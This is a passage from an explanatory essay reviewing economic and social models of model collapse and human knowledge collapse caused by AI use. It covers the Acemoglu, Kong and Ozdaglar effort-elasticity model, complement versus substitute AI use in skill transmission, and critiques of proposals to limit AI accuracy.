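A somewhat larger model, already trained on a lot of other text, kept 59% of its rarer words after ten generations without fresh text. Even a little human writing slows the loss, and developers can prevent it by keeping old text.

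Old text is less useful when the facts change. Le also trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave answers that had once been true. Models that carried over what earlier versions had learned did better when the facts stayed the same, but kept more outdated facts when they changed.

Le then let the people who write the training text ask the model instead of finding things out themselves. They stop finding things out once the model is reliable enough that doing so isn't worth the effort, so the amount of effort required determines how reliable the model ends up. Even with an archive of what people knew in 2020, somebody still has to learn what has changed since.

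*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how this could leave everyone worse off, including people who don't use AI. In its model, two people work on something together, such as a report, and share the benefit equally. In one illustration, each person's work adds 2.25 to both people's payoffs and subtracts 2 from the payoff of the person who does it. If both work by hand, each gains 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5.

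Doing the work with AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, and at first the result is just as good, so people switch. But the more people use AI, the worse its work becomes. The switching stops when half of them use it. By then an AI report is worth only 1.75 to each partner, so the 0.5 a user loses from the poorer report cancels the 0.5 he saves in effort. His partner also loses 0.5, but the user has no reason to consider that. Everyone now averages 2.25 instead of 2.5.

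Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would do the task without AI and the AI's quality falls fast enough that some of them keep working by hand. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as transcribing a routine meeting, they find that people gain even if quality falls.

The weak point is the assumption that AI gets worse as more people use it. Since 2022, the number of users has grown enormously, and models have become far more capable. Any harm from recycled text has so far been smaller than the gains from better training, though it could still be reducing those gains.

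### Handing over part of the work or most of it

Copying can also slow a group's progress by making its members too alike. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* builds on Henrich's model of skill, in which most learners fall short of the master but a few surpass him. It uses "complement" for people who take suggestions from AI but do most of the work, and "substitute" for people who let AI do most of it. Both kinds of AI use bring the average copy closer to the master's work and make copies less varied.

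In the paper's main comparison, complement use cuts the typical shortfall, *α*, by 20% and the spread, *β*, by 5%. Substitute use cuts both by half. We can put these figures into Henrich's equation for a group of 1,000 learners and a skill with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1:

| How everyone learns | How far the average learner falls short of the master | Change in the group's skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
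| Without AI | 6.4 | +0.49 |
| AI as a complement | 5.1 | +1.51 |
| AI as a substitute | 3.2 | +0.24 |

A person who hands most of the work to AI gets closest to the master, but a group whose members all do this improves half as fast as one without AI, because fewer learners surpass the master. In the paper's simulation, the group that used AI as a substitute led at first, but the group that used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

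People in the model tend to adopt the habits of more skilled people. At any given moment, substitute users look more skilled, so their habit spreads through the population when everyone mixes freely. Complement use can prevail if the population is divided into separate groups, because a group that uses AI lightly then has time to pull ahead in skill before substitute use reaches it. In one set of simulations, this happened only when people learned from their own group more than nine times out of ten.

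The advantage of complement use depends heavily on its reducing the spread by only 5%. If it reduced the spread by 20%, the same proportion as the shortfall, the group would gain only 0.39 per generation, less than without AI. The paper acknowledges that its model lacks strong empirical validation. The experiments on stories and product ideas suggest that AI reduces variety, but they don't measure *β* for a skill that people pass on. In Go, however, AI helped professionals make new moves that were also better.

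It also leaves open how long a generation lasts. If a generation is 25 years, complement use would take 450 years to pull ahead, and AI will have changed beyond recognition by then. If a generation is each year's intake of trainees, it would take 18 years.

### Shared knowledge that needs constant renewal

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) contains the best-known model of losses that build on themselves. It divides what a person needs to know into general knowledge and context-specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and which treatments exist, and context-specific knowledge of the patient in front of her. In the model, knowing the patient's symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

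When a doctor studies a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also a little about medicine, which eventually reaches other doctors. She does the work for her patient, and her contribution to medicine, a learning externality, is too small for her to take into account. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare bug gains little by explaining the fix on Stack Overflow.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. The model combines renewal and decay in one rule:

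1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *aE*(*t*)) + *s*

*X* is the precision of the group's shared knowledge, so a higher *X* means smaller errors. *E* is the total effort people put into learning, and *a* is how much each unit of effort adds to what everyone knows. The drift, *s*, is how much the world changes from one period to the next. In each period, people's effort makes shared knowledge more precise, and then changes in the world make it less precise.

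Suppose *s* is 0.1. This is where the rule leads for different amounts of effort, with the chance that shared knowledge is close enough to the truth to be useful:

| Contribution from effort (*aE*) | Precision (*X*) | Chance that it is close enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every period | settles near 3.6 | 94% |
| 1 in every period | settles near 2.7 | 90% |
| None for 10 periods, starting from 3.6 | 0.8 | 62% |
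| None for 50 periods, starting from 3.6 | 0.2 | 34% |

If people halve their effort and then hold it steady, the group's knowledge loses only a quarter of its precision and remains nearly as useful as before. If they stop altogether, its precision falls towards zero. Losses therefore build on themselves only if people keep reducing their effort as knowledge declines.

### Why better advice can reduce effort

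In the model, AI gives each person advice about their own case. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind agentic AI, which can act for a user as well as answer questions, for example by picking investments to suit a person's plans. Good advice makes a person's own effort less valuable. Suppose that, without AI, a unit of effort raises a doctor's chance of judging a patient correctly from 52% to 78%. If the AI's advice has already brought her chance to 97%, the same effort raises it only to 98%, so she would be sensible to spend the time on something else.

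Her patients are better off for now. But if every doctor does the same, less new knowledge reaches the profession, and *X* falls. That gives doctors less reason to study individual cases, because understanding a patient is useful only when the general knowledge is also right. If it is right 62% of the time instead of 94%, more of their effort is wasted. They then put in even less effort, and *X* falls again.

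Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people respond when the reward for effort falls. A 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 41% if it is 5. In the model, the critical value is 4.

This value comes from what happens when very little shared knowledge is left. If *X* then halves, the group needs only about a quarter as much effort to stop it from falling further. With an elasticity of 5, people supply about 18% as much effort as before, which isn't enough, so *X* keeps falling. With an elasticity of 2, they supply about half, so *X* recovers.

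Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI still lowers the level at which shared knowledge settles, but the group can't become trapped in a collapse. Above 4, a group can keep its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed. Past a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and shared knowledge falls to zero. Just below that accuracy, a group can still keep a substantial amount, so a small improvement in AI could start a decline.

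AI can therefore leave people better off when it is moderately accurate and worse off when it is very accurate. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) criticizes social media posts for turning this result into a claim that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. The model shows only that collapse is possible under certain conditions.

### Making AI less accurate on purpose

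Acemoglu and colleagues work out what a regulator should do if those conditions hold. The regulator would first block AI's personal advice completely until shared knowledge recovered, so that people had to learn for themselves. It would then allow the advice again but permanently limit its accuracy, for example by adding random errors. If there were still enough shared knowledge, the regulator could skip the block.

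This proposal has serious problems. It would require someone to give patients worse medical advice than was available, for the sake of future patients. The model makes that harm look small because it compares policies by their average results over an unlimited time, so anything people suffer during a temporary ban does not affect the comparison.

The regulator would also have little room for error. For very large communities, the paper's formulas put the best level of accuracy at more than 80% of the level at which collapse becomes certain. Setting the limit 25% above the best level could therefore cause a collapse, and nobody knows what either level is.

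Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to define accuracy or check it in other countries. They think limits are more realistic within particular professions, some of which already have rules about how members give advice.

The model also supports the less drastic policy of sharing more of what people learn. If people make half as much effort but twice as much of what they learn reaches others, *aE* stays at 2 and *X* stays near 3.6. A shared record of staff members' chatbot conversations might achieve some of this. Better sharing always leaves people better off in the model, but it has diminishing returns. Making a very large community ten times larger raises the AI accuracy it can withstand by only a fixed amount.

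Fetzer objects in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that the model leaves out who profits. Companies can sell personal predictions and advice but earn little by checking claims or adding to what everyone knows. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and other bodies to do more of this checking. Kallel and El Louadi would also rather strengthen the sharing of knowledge that people have checked than weaken AI.

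### People whose main work is teaching

Everyone in the model learns for their own benefit and adds to general knowledge only by accident. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies contain people whose main work is passing on knowledge. Robbins cites research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women are past childbearing age in every human population they studied, including hunter-gatherers. These women remain productive and help look after the young. A grandmother doesn't stop teaching because a chatbot gives her grandson less reason to learn, and the same could be true of a professor or a senior nurse.

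Under the rule for *X*, a few such people could keep the group's precision from falling to zero. Suppose everyone else stops contributing, so that *aE* falls from 2 to zero, but teachers still add 0.1 in each period, a twentieth of the original contribution. With *s* at 0.1, precision settles near 0.95, more than a quarter of its original level. The group's knowledge is then close enough to the truth about 67% of the time.

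Robbins is therefore right that such people remove the zero point, but there is still a decline, since 67% is much worse than 94%. Shared knowledge in the model loses precision because the world changes, so teachers who repeat what was true thirty years ago add nothing. They must keep finding out what is new or learn it from people who do.

Older experts will also need successors. The neighbour can teach people to boil beans hard because somebody taught her and she then cooked for decades. If today's beginners learn less, there will be fewer people like her in thirty years. Robbins treats older experts as a permanent feature of human populations, but future older people may not have the same expertise. Robbins' proposal partly addresses this by creating paid positions in medicine, law, engineering and education for experienced people to correct AI's output. These people could also train their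 successors if beginners worked alongside them.

### When AI adds to what everyone knows

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is already false in mathematics, where AI has proved new theorems. Kallel and El Louadi give AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes as another example. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such contributions by adding a fixed amount to *X* in each period. This removes the zero point, just as adding a fixed amount for Robbins' teachers does.

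They conclude that their main results survive as long as AI can't fully replace what people discover. They reach this conclusion by making AI's personal advice more accurate while holding its discoveries constant, but in practice the same progress may improve both. Suppose better AI halves people's contribution from 2 to 1 but adds 2 of its own. The total rises to 3, and *X* settles near 4.2, higher than the 3.6 it reached without AI. If AI adds only 0.5, the total falls to 1.5 and *X* settles near 3.2. So the extension rules out a complete collapse but doesn't show whether people end up knowing more or less.

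People also can't use a discovery until it reaches them. A proof that nobody understands adds to recorded knowledge, but a doctor can't interpret the advice she gets using a medical principle that exists only inside a model.

AI could also help people share what they already know. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that it might turn a programmer's quick fix into clear documentation, which would raise *a* even if effort fell. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for a similar effect in another extension, but still find that very accurate AI destroys shared knowledge unless sharing improves fast enough. The required speed depends on the elasticity of effort. The trap also becomes less likely if people can contribute to general knowledge without much extra effort. If halving their effort reduces their contribution by only about 30%, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8.

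The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge is harder to defend. It is reasonable for a doctor who has to interpret a test result. But a man who boils his beans thoroughly because a chatbot told him to is as safe as a neighbour who knows that boiling destroys a toxin in them. Many people drive to places they couldn't find on a map by following directions. If AI can carry out a task itself, the user may need even less understanding. Where advice works on its own, people would lose much less from a decline in general knowledge than the model predicts, at least while the advice stays good.

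In the model, the accuracy of AI is fixed, so its advice does not get worse. Kallel and El Louadi think accuracy would fall, since AI draws on the same shared knowledge as everyone else. A fall in accuracy would make the spiral more dangerous, but would also give researchers a way to detect it.

### What nobody has measured

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi say the model depends critically on this elasticity, which hasn't been measured. Some experiments on learning show that people make less effort when they have AI. Barcaui's students, for example, spent much less time preparing their talks when they had ChatGPT. But we can't calculate the elasticity from these results, because we don't know how much less an hour of study was worth to a student who had ChatGPT.

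The elasticity probably varies widely. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI makes it less necessary. Someone who needs a single answer about a tax form has no such reason. Kallel and El Louadi therefore expect shared knowledge to shrink in some fields and hold up in others, and an average for the whole economy would hide this.

They propose studying organisations that introduce AI at different times and counting what people contribute for others to use, such as documentation and public explanations. They think people who stop contributing completely do more to drive a collapse than those who contribute a little less, so the study would need to separate the two groups. Even a careful study would measure the response over only a few years, whereas the model depends on what people do over the long run. A move into private chats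 could also look like a loss of knowledge.

The drift, *s*, is unknown too. It must be close to zero for boiling beans and much higher for software. If *s* were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a group with *aE* = 1 would reach a precision of about 9.5, and ten periods after everyone stopped contributing, it would still have about half of that. Researchers might estimate the drift by checking how quickly the advice in old manuals stops working. The yield, *a*, is harder to measure, because researchers would have to trace how much of what one person learns eventually reaches others. No one has put AI's contribution on the same scale as people's, or shown how close any real group is to the point where a collapse would begin.

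Kallel and El Louadi suggest one test that doesn't require all these numbers. If the spiral is real, AI's advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. Programming is an obvious place to look, because Stack Overflow has almost stopped growing. So far AI has become much better at programming, which counts against a rapid spiral there. But programs can be tested automatically, so developers can improve models without fresh answers from people. Nursing and building repairs would be a harder test, because much of the advice there can be checked only by someone who tries it and reports what happened.
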